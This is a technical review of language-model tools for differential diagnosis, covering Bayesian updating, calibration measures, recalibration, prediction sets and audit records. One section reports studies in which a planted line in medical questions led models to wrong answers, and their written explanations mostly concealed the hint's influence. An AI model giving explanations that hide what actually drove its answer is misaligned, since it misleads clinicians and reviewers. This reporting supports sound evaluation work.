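*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) does at least part of the updating outside the language model. It is designed to interview patients whose records are incomplete, and it repeats four steps.

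The model first reads the case and lists five diagnoses, each with a confidence score from 0.1 to 1. Under the prompt, scores of 0.9 and above are for diagnoses expected to be correct, and scores below 0.6 are for unlikely ones. These scores are not yet probabilities, since they can add up to more than 1; two diagnoses could both get 0.8, for example. Wong and colleagues need the scores only to rank the diagnoses sensibly.

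Next, the model writes five questions. Four compare the leading diagnosis with each of the others, to find evidence against the leading one. The fifth is meant to find diseases that aren't on the list.

To choose among these questions, the model imagines that the patient answers "yes" to each one and writes the list that would result, then does the same for "no". Code compares the lists using a measure called information gain:

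IG = H(now) − ½ H(after yes) − ½ H(after no)

H is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 1 bit for two equally likely diagnoses and 0 when one diagnosis is certain. If two diagnoses are at 50% each, a question whose answer would raise one or the other to 90% reduces entropy by 0.53 bits. A question whose answer would raise one or the other only to 60% reduces it by 0.03 bits.

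MedClarify combines information gain, weighted 0.5, with two other measures, weighted 0.35 and 0.15. One of these favors questions whose "yes" and "no" answers lead to different kinds of disease, as grouped by the chapters of the International Classification of Diseases. The other favors answers that keep the list broad. In a sample case of a 50-year-old man with severe pain low in his chest, a simpler system's questions were mostly about the heart, lungs and chest wall, and its diagnosis was a heart problem. MedClarify's questions also covered vomiting and alcohol, and it correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas.

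The two halves in the formula are a shortcut that treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely. Suppose a symptom occurs in 4% of patients with disease A and never in disease B, and the two diseases start at 50% each. A "yes" would confirm disease A, but only 2% of patients would answer "yes". The formula gives the question an expected gain of 0.50 bits, when the true value is 0.02. Gorry and Barnett's 1968 program avoided this mistake by weighting each possible result by its probability.

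In the last step, after the patient has answered, code applies Bayes' rule with the previous list as the prior. A new diagnosis gets the average prior of the existing ones, so that it isn't ruled out from the start. The code then flattens the result slightly by temperature scaling, raising each probability to the power 1/1.1 and rescaling the total to 100%. For example, if one diagnosis is at 97% and four others are at 0.75% each, the leading diagnosis drops to 95.4%.

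MedClarify stops asking questions after ten, or earlier if the leading diagnosis passes 97% or is more than 85 points ahead of the next. The 97% rule is redundant, because a diagnosis above 97% is at least 94 points ahead. In the hardest test, MedClarify asked almost nine questions on average, so it usually came close to the ten-question limit.

Bayes' rule also requires a likelihood for each answer, and it isn't clear that MedClarify has a proper one. Wong and colleagues define the likelihood in the standard way, but they describe using the model only to score diagnoses, write questions and generate possible answers. They describe the update as adjusting the model's new scores based on the old list. If the calculation uses those new scores as likelihoods, it counts evidence twice, because the model bases them on the whole case so far, including answers that the old list already reflects.

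### What MedClarify's results show

Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 written cases, with another language model playing the patient. In the hardest version, MedClarify was given only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. With the open model Llama 3.3 as its base, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 36.1%, 46.1% and 48.4% of cases in three collections. A system that asked questions without the selection method did so in 28.0%, 41.2% and 44.3%.

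MedClarify's average lead over that system was 5.7 points. It led the same model diagnosing from the opening lines alone by 26.9 points, so most of the gain came simply from asking questions. On one collection, its lead was 2.3 points with the stronger GPT-5.1, compared with 4.9 with Llama.

The effect on the stated probabilities was larger. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 points for the simpler system and 16 for MedClarify. This doesn't prove that Bayes' rule was responsible for the improvement, because MedClarify also asked better questions and used temperature scaling, which lowers high probabilities by design.

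Wong and colleagues argue that clinicians could use the successive lists to follow the reasoning and override it. The lists make this possible, but the experiments used simulated patients and included no clinicians. The simulated patients answered clearly and gave one fact at a time, which real patients often don't do.

### BALAR and ACTMED

*BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) separates the model's work from the arithmetic more fully. Before the conversation starts, the model breaks the problem into a few unknowns, each with a short list of possible values. For a patient with headaches, one unknown is the pattern of the attacks, which may be acute, chronic or episodic. The model also writes questions, with a set of possible answers to each.

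The model then labels each value "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely" instead of giving it a number, and does the same for each answer under each value. Code turns the labels into fixed weights, picks the question with the highest expected information gain, and applies Bayes' rule. Unlike MedClarify, it weights each possible answer by its probability. When the patient replies in their own words, the model labels how well the reply fits each expected answer, and the code updates the probabilities. If the remaining questions seem unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in the rounds left, the model adds another unknown and writes new questions.

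A doctor could check such labels much more easily than a table of decimals. If she changed "unlikely" to "likely", the code could recalculate everything that depends on it. But the labels are less precise than decimals. With invented weights of 4, 2 and 1, a likely, a neutral and an unlikely value would start at 57%, 29% and 14%. A condition that affects one patient in ten and one that affects one in a million would both be labeled "unlikely" and start at 14%.

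The calculation also ends before the final diagnosis. The code passes the most probable combination of values to the model, which reads it along with the conversation and writes the answer. A doctor could follow every update correctly and still not know whether the answer came from those updates.

BALAR reached 73.6% accuracy with the open model Qwen2.5-32B on 140 multiple-choice skin cases and other clinical problems adapted for interviews. The best competing method reached about 56%, and the same model reached 83.6% when it had all the facts from the start. The 73.6% figure is biased upward because it comes from the best of several settings tried on the same cases. When Echarghaoui and colleagues chose the settings on half the cases and tested them on the rest, BALAR stayed ahead in four of six comparisons, most of them on detective stories and puzzles.

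They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. With a fixed set of settings, accuracy was 67.9%. It fell to 61.4% when the model chose the questions, to 58.6% when it could not add unknowns, and to 52.1% when the questions were random. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the advantage over letting the model choose the questions could be due to chance. None of these tests compared calculated updates with model-written ones, which is the comparison a clinician would most want to see.

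A further experiment suggests that some of the benefit remains without the calculation. Echarghaoui and colleagues trained a small model on BALAR's records to write a summary of the probabilities and choose the next question itself. When a separate model diagnosed patients from the small model's interviews, its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 72.9%, and to 75.6% after further training rewarded the small model for informative questions. The small model had learned to ask better questions, but the accuracy scores don't measure whether its summaries were right.

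*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) describes ACTMED, which chooses laboratory tests and scans as well as questions. In each round, the model estimates the probability of a disease, such as chronic kidney disease. It generates several plausible results for each available test and estimates the probability again for each result. Code calculates how far these results would move the probability, on average, and divides that by a measure of the test's cost. The clinician reviews the suggested test, carries it out and enters the real result, so she can object in every round.

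ACTMED measures the movement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a disease that goes from probability p to probability q, this is:

KL = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues prefer to measure a test's value by the divergence between the probabilities before and after it, rather than by the drop in entropy, because a useful result can make a doctor less certain. If a test raises the probability of a disease from 5% to 40%, entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits, which would count as a loss of information, whereas the divergence counts the change as a large gain. For probabilities that obey Bayes' rule, the two measures give the same average over all possible results, so the choice matters mainly because the model's probabilities may not obey it.

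ACTMED stops when no remaining test is expected to change the probability enough, relative to its current distance from 50%. It treats each disease separately, so a patient can have a high probability of two diseases at once. The language model produces the probabilities both before and after each result, and code only chooses the tests. In this respect, ACTMED is closer to MAI-DxO than to BALAR.

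The method depends on the model generating realistic results. For blood tests and similar measurements in diabetes, hepatitis C and kidney disease, the values GPT-4o generated had roughly the same spread as real ones, with average distances of 0.08 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. A realistic spread is necessary, but it doesn't show that the model links results to the right disease.

### Whether the revisions obey Bayes' rule

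Anyone with access to a tool can check its revisions in a few minutes, because Bayes' rule has consequences that don't depend on knowing the true likelihoods:

- The same findings in a different order should give the same final list.
- If a disease is ten times rarer in one group of patients than in another, the same findings should give it one tenth of the odds.
- The probability before a test should equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. For the breathless patient, an 18% chance of 44% and an 82% chance of 15% average out at the original 20%.

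The headline results of the four systems don't test these properties, but Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models often strayed from the correct probabilities, although extra training helped. Wong and colleagues offer an explanation for diagnosis lists in particular. A model that writes new scores after every answer processes the case again rather than revising its old scores, even if the screen makes it look like a revision. The new scores tend to depend on the same few striking details and may not take the model's earlier reasoning into account. The ranking can then change for reasons unrelated to the latest finding, and a clinician who attributes the change to that finding would be wrong.

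Code does not automatically solve the problem. MedClarify makes the probabilities in its list more even after every answer. If the adjusted list becomes the next prior, as the description implies, earlier answers count for less than later ones, and the order of the questions affects the diagnosis. Suppose an answer favors pancreatitis over a heart attack by 4 to 1. It shifts the final odds by a factor of 3.5 if it is the last of ten answers, but by only 1.7 if it is the first.

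Base rates, meaning how common each disease is, are a weak point too. MedClarify starts all its candidates at equal probability, so it treats rare and common diseases as equally likely unless the model's scores correct for the difference. Wong and colleagues note that designers could use better information to set the starting probabilities. Tests built on famous cases are unlikely to expose this weakness. The *New England Journal*'s cases include many rare diseases, so a model that favors rare diagnoses can do well on them and still alarm many ordinary patients.

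The evidence is better on early collapse, in which a model drops the alternatives too soon. *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* (2024) tested ChatGPT-3.5 on forty published cases. When asked for a list of possible diagnoses, the model included the right one in 17 cases. When it was then asked to narrow the list to the most likely diagnosis, without new findings, it discarded the right answer in six of those 17. Picking one diagnosis from a list always carries this risk, but a doctor who saw only the final answer would not know that the right one had been on the list.

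### The study of 21 models

Much newer models still have trouble with the list. In April 2026, Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues published a study of 21 general-purpose language models in *JAMA Network Open*. During 2025, they gave the models 29 standard cases in stages, and medical students marked the answers at each stage against the MSD Manual, a medical reference. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly at producing the differential, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses, Mass General Brigham study*.

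The researchers also combined five skills, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests, into one score, which HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes as the area of a polygon. On a chart with five evenly spaced spokes, a model with full marks on four skills and zero on differential diagnosis would cover only 60% of the area, although its average mark would be 80%. A model that is weak only at differential diagnosis therefore scores lower than it would on a simple average.

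The two results differ partly because the tasks differ. The model gives a single final diagnosis after seeing the later findings, but for a differential it has to choose several diagnoses while much is still unknown, which is also when a doctor has most use for a list. M3 Global Research, which surveys doctors, summarizes the problem as a tendency to settle on one diagnosis too early when several are still possible.

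Another study from the same spring seems to contradict this. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1, an older model than GPT-5, outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) presents the result as progress, since earlier models had struggled with uncertainty and with differentials. The disagreement probably has more to do with what each study compared its models with than with the models' ages, since the older model got the better review. Rao's team used a reference work, while the o1 study used doctors, whose own lists are often incomplete, so a model could beat most doctors and still leave out diagnoses that a textbook would include.

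Newer models get more final diagnoses right. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 led the tests of MAI-DxO. In Wong and colleagues' simpler question-asking system, GPT-5.1 ranked the right diagnosis first in 48.1% of cases in one collection, compared with 41.2% for Llama 3.3. Both results count only the diagnosis in first place, so they don't show whether newer models write better lists. Rao's team has shown that a model can do well on that measure and badly on the differential.

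## Whether the stated probabilities are accurate

Top-k accuracy scores a correct first diagnosis the same whether the tool gave it a probability of 51% or 99%, although a doctor might order another test at 51% and start treatment at 99%. Researchers check the stated probabilities by comparing them with the outcomes of cases whose diagnoses are known.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the diagnoses prove correct. If a tool is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 diagnoses it puts at 70% are correct. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate correct diagnoses from incorrect ones, regardless of how high or low the probabilities are overall. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the likelihood that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis has a higher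 stated probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Three invented tools each diagnose 100 patients and rank the right diagnosis first in 60 of them:

| Tool | Stated probability of the leading diagnosis | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for everyone | 60% for all 100 patients (60 correct) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
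| Useful order, numbers too high | 95% for 50 patients (45 correct), 85% for the other 50 (15 correct) | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Useful order, accurate numbers | 90% for 50 patients (45 correct), 30% for the other 50 (15 correct) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

The tool that gives every patient 60% is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help a doctor decide which patients to reassess. A doctor who knew to distrust the overconfident tool's 85% estimates would catch 35 of its 40 errors, even though that tool is badly calibrated.

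The calibration error in the table is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated probability, often ten of them, and average the gap between probability and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average stated probability in bin|

Half of the overconfident tool's answers have a gap of 5 points and half have a gap of 55 points, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.30.

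The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the diagnosis is correct and 0 if it is not. A diagnosis given a 95% probability has a squared difference of 0.0025 if it is correct and 0.9025 if it is not. Lower scores are better, and poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score.

An expected calibration error (ECE) calculated from a handful of cases is unreliable. In *Aletheia*, Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) report an ECE of 0.275 for a diagnosis tool that runs without internet access in African clinics, but they tested it on only ten cases, so a single different result could have moved the figure by as much as 0.1. Overall results can also hide overconfidence on particular kinds of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right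 every time in most of the test conditions, at an average confidence of 75% to 85%, so it was mildly underconfident overall. But when signs of Alzheimer-type disease and depression conflicted, it was right in only four of nine trials, at an average confidence of 73%.

### Why a calibrated first place is not a calibrated list

The invented display for the breathless patient gave embolism 50%, pneumonia 25%, a strained chest wall 10%, pericarditis 5% and anything else 10%. Suppose that many patients get exactly this list and half of them do have an embolism. The probability for the leading diagnosis is then calibrated. But pericarditis might be the answer in 25% of these patients and pneumonia in only 5%, so a doctor who dismissed pericarditis because the display gave it 5% would be wrong one time in four. Checking only the leading diagnosis would not reveal these errors.

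A version of the Brier score covers the whole list by adding up the squared differences for every entry. It runs from 0 to 2. The display above scores 0.335 if the patient has an embolism, 0.835 if she has pneumonia and 1.235 if she has pericarditis.

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) tested 13 models on 191 cases in neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and spine. The models requested scans and, after each request, updated a list of four diagnoses whose probabilities added up to 100%. One score is the probability placed on correct or clinically acceptable diagnoses minus the probability placed on all others. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on the final list, at 0.53, which means it placed about 77% of its probability on correct or acceptable diagnoses. GPT-5.4 scored 0.18, or about 59%. The models averaged just below zero, so slightly more than half of the probability went to diagnoses that the physicians'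 marking scheme did not accept.

This score measures whether the probability is assigned to sensible diagnoses, but not whether diagnoses given a 10% probability are correct 10% of the time. Like most studies of calibration in diagnosis, *DDx-TRACE* checks this only for the first diagnosis on each list.

### Getting a number from a language model

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model for one. This works with any model and any kind of list, but the model can give the same number for almost every case. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of children's wrist X-rays.

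Software can also read the model's token probabilities. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the prompt labels five diagnoses A to E and asks for one letter, the probabilities of the letters can be used as the probabilities of the diagnoses. This requires a fixed list of diagnoses and access to the token probabilities, which some companies do not offer. Each number is also the probability of a piece of text, not of the patient having a disease. If the model writes its diagnosis freely, the probability is split between "pulmonary embolism" and "blood clot in the lung", although they are the same disease.

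Another option is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If 14 of 20 replies name embolism, embolism gets a probability of 70%. But a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this method on hard clinical problems and found o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models overconfident.

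On exam questions, the token probabilities of models from 2024 were clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the confidence the models stated in writing. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The AUROC was 0.71 to 0.87 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. Both measures worked better in the more accurate models.

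Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested two older open models on data from 660 real hospital patients. They turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked for the probability of sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm and heart failure. They compared the probabilities the models wrote in their answers with those calculated from the models' token probabilities. Both methods had an average AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. The token probabilities were all between 32% and 34%, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and 11% had heart failure. The written probabilities were unstable. With Llama 3, adding the patient's sex to the description cut the expected calibration error (ECE) for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01. A conventional statistical program trained on the hospital's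 own records did better on all three conditions.

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that models stated with the agreement among their repeated replies. It used 94 ultrasound cases with five possible answers each and ran every case 20 times. For Gemini 3 Pro, the AUROC was 0.53 for the confidence stated in its first reply and 0.79 for agreement among replies. The two measures were almost equal for GPT-5, at 0.72 and 0.74, while stated confidence did slightly better for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.71 compared with 0.67 for agreement.

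Han and colleagues also multiplied the share of replies that included a diagnosis by its average stated confidence. If a diagnosis appears in 12 of 20 replies with an average confidence of 80%, it gets 60% × 80%, or 48%. This cut the ECE for GPT-5 from 0.18 for its first stated confidence to 0.10, and for Claude from 0.34 to 0.19. The product is never higher than either percentage, so some of the improvement may simply come from lowering the numbers of overconfident models. They also devised the formula on the same 94 cases they tested it on. Running GPT-5 20 times took an average of 29 minutes per case, although about ten runs seemed to be enough.

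### Results from the newest models

Decision models are a new type of AI model that gives a probability for each answer on a fixed list and writes no text. TypeSafe AI trained one, Jev, to produce probabilities that match observed frequencies, and released it in September 2026. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev and several rivals with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI language model that wrote its probabilities as text. Each rheumatology case had 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses, which included the correct one in 52 cases. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) had earlier tested Jev and GPT-6 Sol on 915 difficult published cases from many specialties, with four candidates each.

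| Model | Cases | Correct | Average probability of chosen diagnosis | ECE | Correct when the probability was 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 52 | 77% | 81% | 0.07 | 23 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna, used as a decision model | 52 | 63% | 70% | 0.11 | 21 of 22 |
| Clef | 52 | 60% | 62% | 0.07 | 5 of 5 |
| Jev | 52 | 50% | 66% | 0.17 | 11 of 13 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 52 | 40% | 73% | 0.33 | 11 of 15 |
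| GPT-6 Sol | 915 | 82% | 91% | 0.08 | 91% of about 650 |
| Jev | 915 | 60% | 70% | 0.11 | 76% of about 160 |

All of these models were overconfident on average. The probabilities GPT-6 Sol wrote were at least as useful as those from models built to provide them, a clear change from the 2024 models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested. But 23 correct answers out of 23 could still mean a true accuracy as low as 86%. In the larger test, GPT-6 Sol gave almost 60 wrong diagnoses a probability of 90% or more.

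Jev was well calibrated on rheumatology exam questions but less so on the rheumatology cases. On 172 exam questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.01 to 0.03, and 98.5% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 90% or more were correct. On the cases, 85% of such answers were correct. A maker's calibration figure from exam questions is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities in a diagnosis list are accurate.

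Both tests also gave the models the full case from the start. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead revealed 1,050 published cases one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. For seven open models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, the ECE of the token probabilities when they committed ranged from 0.31 to 0.78. It rose to between 0.40 and 0.90 when the models reasoned at length first.

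The stated probabilities appear to be inaccurate mainly because the models committed to a diagnosis too early, when the probabilities were least reliable. With extended reasoning, they committed in at least 94% of cases before the findings could settle the diagnosis. When they waited for sufficient evidence, they gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%.

### What breaks calibration

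A tool's probabilities can be accurate in one hospital and wrong in the next because the diseases are more or less common there. Suppose a tool is calibrated in a clinic where 20% of breathless patients have an embolism, and a doctor uses it where only 5% do. If patients with each disease look the same in both places, then by Bayes' rule, a stated 50% probability of embolism should be about 17% in the second place. The tool still ranks patients correctly by their risk of embolism, so measuring its discrimination for embolism would not reveal the error.

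In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they used a decision model to predict which hospital patients would die. The model's AUROC was 0.926, slightly better than a program trained on local data, but its ECE was 0.286 because its probabilities did not reflect how often patients died there. The same problem arises when diagnosing any condition whose frequency varies.

Probabilities for rare diseases are hard to check. If a disease affects one patient in a thousand, researchers need about 10,000 patients to see ten cases. Collections of teaching cases contain more examples, but they overrepresent rare diseases, as the *New England Journal*'s cases do. Physicians rated 91% of the cases in *DDx-TRACE* as rare or extremely rare. The accuracy of stated probabilities also varies between specialties. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language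 Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 exam questions from 20 specialties and found average expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.04 for skin disease to 0.14 for social and preventive medicine.

Calibration also fails when the correct diagnosis is missing from the list. Madrid-García and colleagues tested nine model settings on 18 further rheumatology cases in which none of the candidate diagnoses was correct. Six of the settings still gave at least one wrong candidate a probability of 90% or more. Adding a "None of the above" option barely helped. GPT-6 Luna chose it in four of the 18 cases and GPT-6 Sol in none. An "anything else" row on a diagnosis list is useful only if the tool assigns probability to it when the listed diagnoses are wrong.

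Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found the same weakness on exam questions. GPT-6 Sol selected "I don't know or cannot answer" for 8.6% of the 162 questions where it was the correct choice.

A tool's correct answer can be marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong or outdated. GPT-6 Sol's only error on the rheumatology exam was on a 2011–2012 question about preventing hip fractures, and the official answer may no longer reflect current practice. If 5% of the reference diagnoses in a test are wrong, a tool that always gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 100% will appear to have an ECE of 0.05. Researchers can remove doubtful cases, but this also removes some patients for whom an uncertain list would have been correct. *DDx-TRACE* removed 20 of 211 cases after senior physicians could not settle them.

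### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts the numbers after the model has produced them. Platt scaling, a common method for a single disease, works on the logarithm of the odds:

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

Changing b moves all the probabilities up or down, which corrects for a disease that is more or less common than the tool assumes. Changing a spreads them out or pulls them towards the middle, which corrects for underconfidence or overconfidence. In the embolism example, a = 1 and b = −1.56 turn 50% into 17%. Developers choose the values that best fit a set of local patients with known outcomes.

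Lee and colleagues fitted two such parameters on only 50 to 200 local cases, and the ECE for deaths in hospital fell from 0.286 to 0.007. Temperature scaling, which MedClarify uses to even out the probabilities in its list, has only one parameter. It can make the probabilities more or less extreme, but two diagnoses at 50% each stay at 50% at any setting, so it can't correct for a change in how common they are.

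Neither method improves discrimination. Recalibration could make the overconfident invented tool as accurate as the accurate one because its 95% and 85% already separated patients into different groups, but it could not help the tool that gives everyone 60%. The correction also applies to patients like those in the local sample, and may stop working when the hospital's patients change or the maker updates the model.

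Checking the probabilities in a full diagnosis list takes far more data than checking the probability of a single outcome. If a hospital recalibrates each disease separately, the probabilities no longer add up to 100%, and rescaling them changes the corrected numbers again. If the list changes during an interview, a stated 60% may also be less reliable after two answers than after ten. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) describes a system with 49 candidate diagnoses that handles this by measuring its errors separately at the start and after each of up to ten questions. It uses one group of 441 cases to choose its thresholds and another 441 to measure the remaining error. However, its practice interviews use randomly chosen questions, whereas a working tool chooses its questions deliberately.

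### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of diagnoses that the tool makes just long enough to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It does not give an exact probability for each diagnosis. The usual method, conformal prediction, works with any model that can score the candidates, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

Suppose a hospital has 100 past cases with known diagnoses. It runs the tool on each, notes the probability the tool gave the correct diagnosis, and sorts these 100 numbers from highest to lowest. For a 90% target, the cut-off is the 91st number rather than the 90th, to allow for the small sample. If that number is 15%, the set for each new patient contains every diagnosis with a stated probability of at least 15%. For the breathless patient, the set would be embolism and pneumonia.

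*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applies this method to medical questions, using 30% of each dataset to find the cut-off and the rest to test it. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a set with several entries indicates doubt, a set with one entry indicates confidence, and an empty set means the case is too unusual to classify.

If the past cases and the next patient are drawn at random from the same population, the set will contain the reference diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee is an average over possible patients and possible samples of past cases. With only 100 past cases, a hospital's cut-off could easily produce sets that contain the reference diagnosis for 87% or 93% of its future patients.

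The 90% guarantee is an average across patients, so the chance that a particular patient has one of the diseases in her set may be higher or lower. If 900 of 1,000 patients have common diseases and 100 have rare ones, a tool that always includes the correct common disease but never includes the correct rare one still meets the target. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found a milder version of this problem in three open models. With a target of 90% across all its questions, the models included the right answer in 85%, 95% and 90% of the diagnosis questions. The model that reached only 85% also had the shortest sets, with an average of 1.09 answers, so its sets suggested the least uncertainty.

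The guarantee also does not limit the length of the set, so a weak tool may need to list 20 diseases to reach 90%. It no longer holds if the hospital's mix of patients changes. It covers only whether the set includes the reference diagnosis, so errors in the reference diagnoses of past cases carry over into the cut-off.

*Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) considers a clinician who proposes a set of diagnoses, sees the AI's version and then revises the proposal. The AI's sets influence what the clinician proposes next, so a cut-off from past cases is no longer valid. The paper's method instead adjusts the cut-offs after each case, once the true diagnosis is known. It sets separate limits for two kinds of failure: the AI drops a correct diagnosis that the clinician had included, or it fails to add one that the clinician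 had missed.

The method limits the share of failures over a long run of cases, whatever the clinician does. But the share is out of all cases, which can make a limit weaker than it appears. If clinicians miss the correct diagnosis in 10% of cases, a 5% limit on failures to add it would allow half of those misses to go uncorrected. The method also needs the true diagnosis after every case, and hospitals often learn it late or never. Noorani and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis using language models in place of clinicians. Their tests with people used only picture puzzles.

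## Whether clinicians can follow how the list changes

Even when a tool is well calibrated, a doctor who sees embolism listed at 59% needs to know which findings produced that number, because one of them may be out of date, misread or copied from another patient's notes.

### What a usable record contains

At morbidity and mortality conferences, hospital staff review missed diagnoses by asking what the team knew at each step and why it did or didn't order a test. To ask the same about a diagnosis list, a reviewer needs a record with four parts:

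- the information the tool had at each step
- every option it considered, with its probability, including the options it didn't choose
- the action that followed, and the rule that led from the probabilities to the action
- a way to remove or replace a finding and run the case again.

Unless the record shows what information the tool had at each step, a reviewer can't tell whether the tool gave a raised D-dimer little weight or hadn't yet received the result. The record also needs to include the diagnoses ranked below the first, so that a reviewer can see whether aortic dissection was a close second or missing from the list.

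Only the rerun tests whether the latest finding caused the change, since a language model's probabilities can change for unrelated reasons. In the earlier Bayesian example, withdrawing the X-ray showed how much the result depended on it. Rerunning the tool without the finding applies the same check when nobody can inspect the arithmetic.

### Why a written explanation can mislead

A language model's written explanation can't replace such a record, because even a clear explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what determined the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can be complete and correct even if its stated reasoning didn't cause its answer, and calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current methods for rating models' clinical reasoning.

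Planted hints provide the most direct evidence, because the experimenters know exactly what they changed. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions and added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's did in about half of the cases. A doctor reading an explanation that didn't mention the hint would see a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from. A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could mislead a model in a similar way.

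Other models acknowledge hints more often. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models that reason at length before answering. When a hint had swayed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it 69.7% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so a hospital would have to test the model it uses.

Experiments that remove evidence are harder to interpret. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the parts of the question behind its reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, using 150 questions and six mostly small or older models. They found that 23.3% of the clinical concepts the models cited affected the answer.

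These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because an answer can stay the same even when a finding that mattered is removed. For the breathless patient, leaving out the D-dimer lowers the probability of embolism from 59% to 44%, but embolism stays at the top of the list. If a test measured only whether the answer changed, the D-dimer would appear unused. Bolla and colleagues found that removals changed correct answers less often than wrong ones (21% compared with 40%), and suggest that the models had reached many correct answers by shortcuts. But easy cases in which many findings support the same diagnosis would produce the same pattern.

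Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed sentences from the models' written reasoning instead of findings from the question. On 486 medical questions, removing any one sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time, compared with 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode. They also had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge whether film reviews were positive. Telling it to explain why each step was necessary made it write more steps, but the share of steps that affected the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

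A doctor can still use a written explanation to decide which finding to check first. She has to change that finding in the input and see whether the list changes to learn whether the diagnosis depended on it.

### How Decision2Care keeps a record

Bao, Wu and colleagues built Decision2Care around such a record and described it in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (November 2026). The system pairs a decision model, normally Jev, with a controller, an ordinary program that follows fixed rules. The controller asks the model typed questions, which have a fixed set of answers, either a list of options or yes and no. The model returns a probability for each answer, and the system writes no explanations.

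A diagnosis proceeds as follows:

1. The model reads the patient's history and gives a probability to each available action, such as examining the patient, ordering laboratory tests, ordering a scan or making the final diagnosis.
2. The controller carries out the most probable action.
3. If that action is a laboratory order, the model answers a yes/no question about each test in a group, and the controller orders those with a probability of at least 50%.
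4. The controller adds the results to the patient's information, and the next round starts.
5. Once "final diagnosis" is the most probable action, the model works down the International Classification of Diseases from chapter to individual code.

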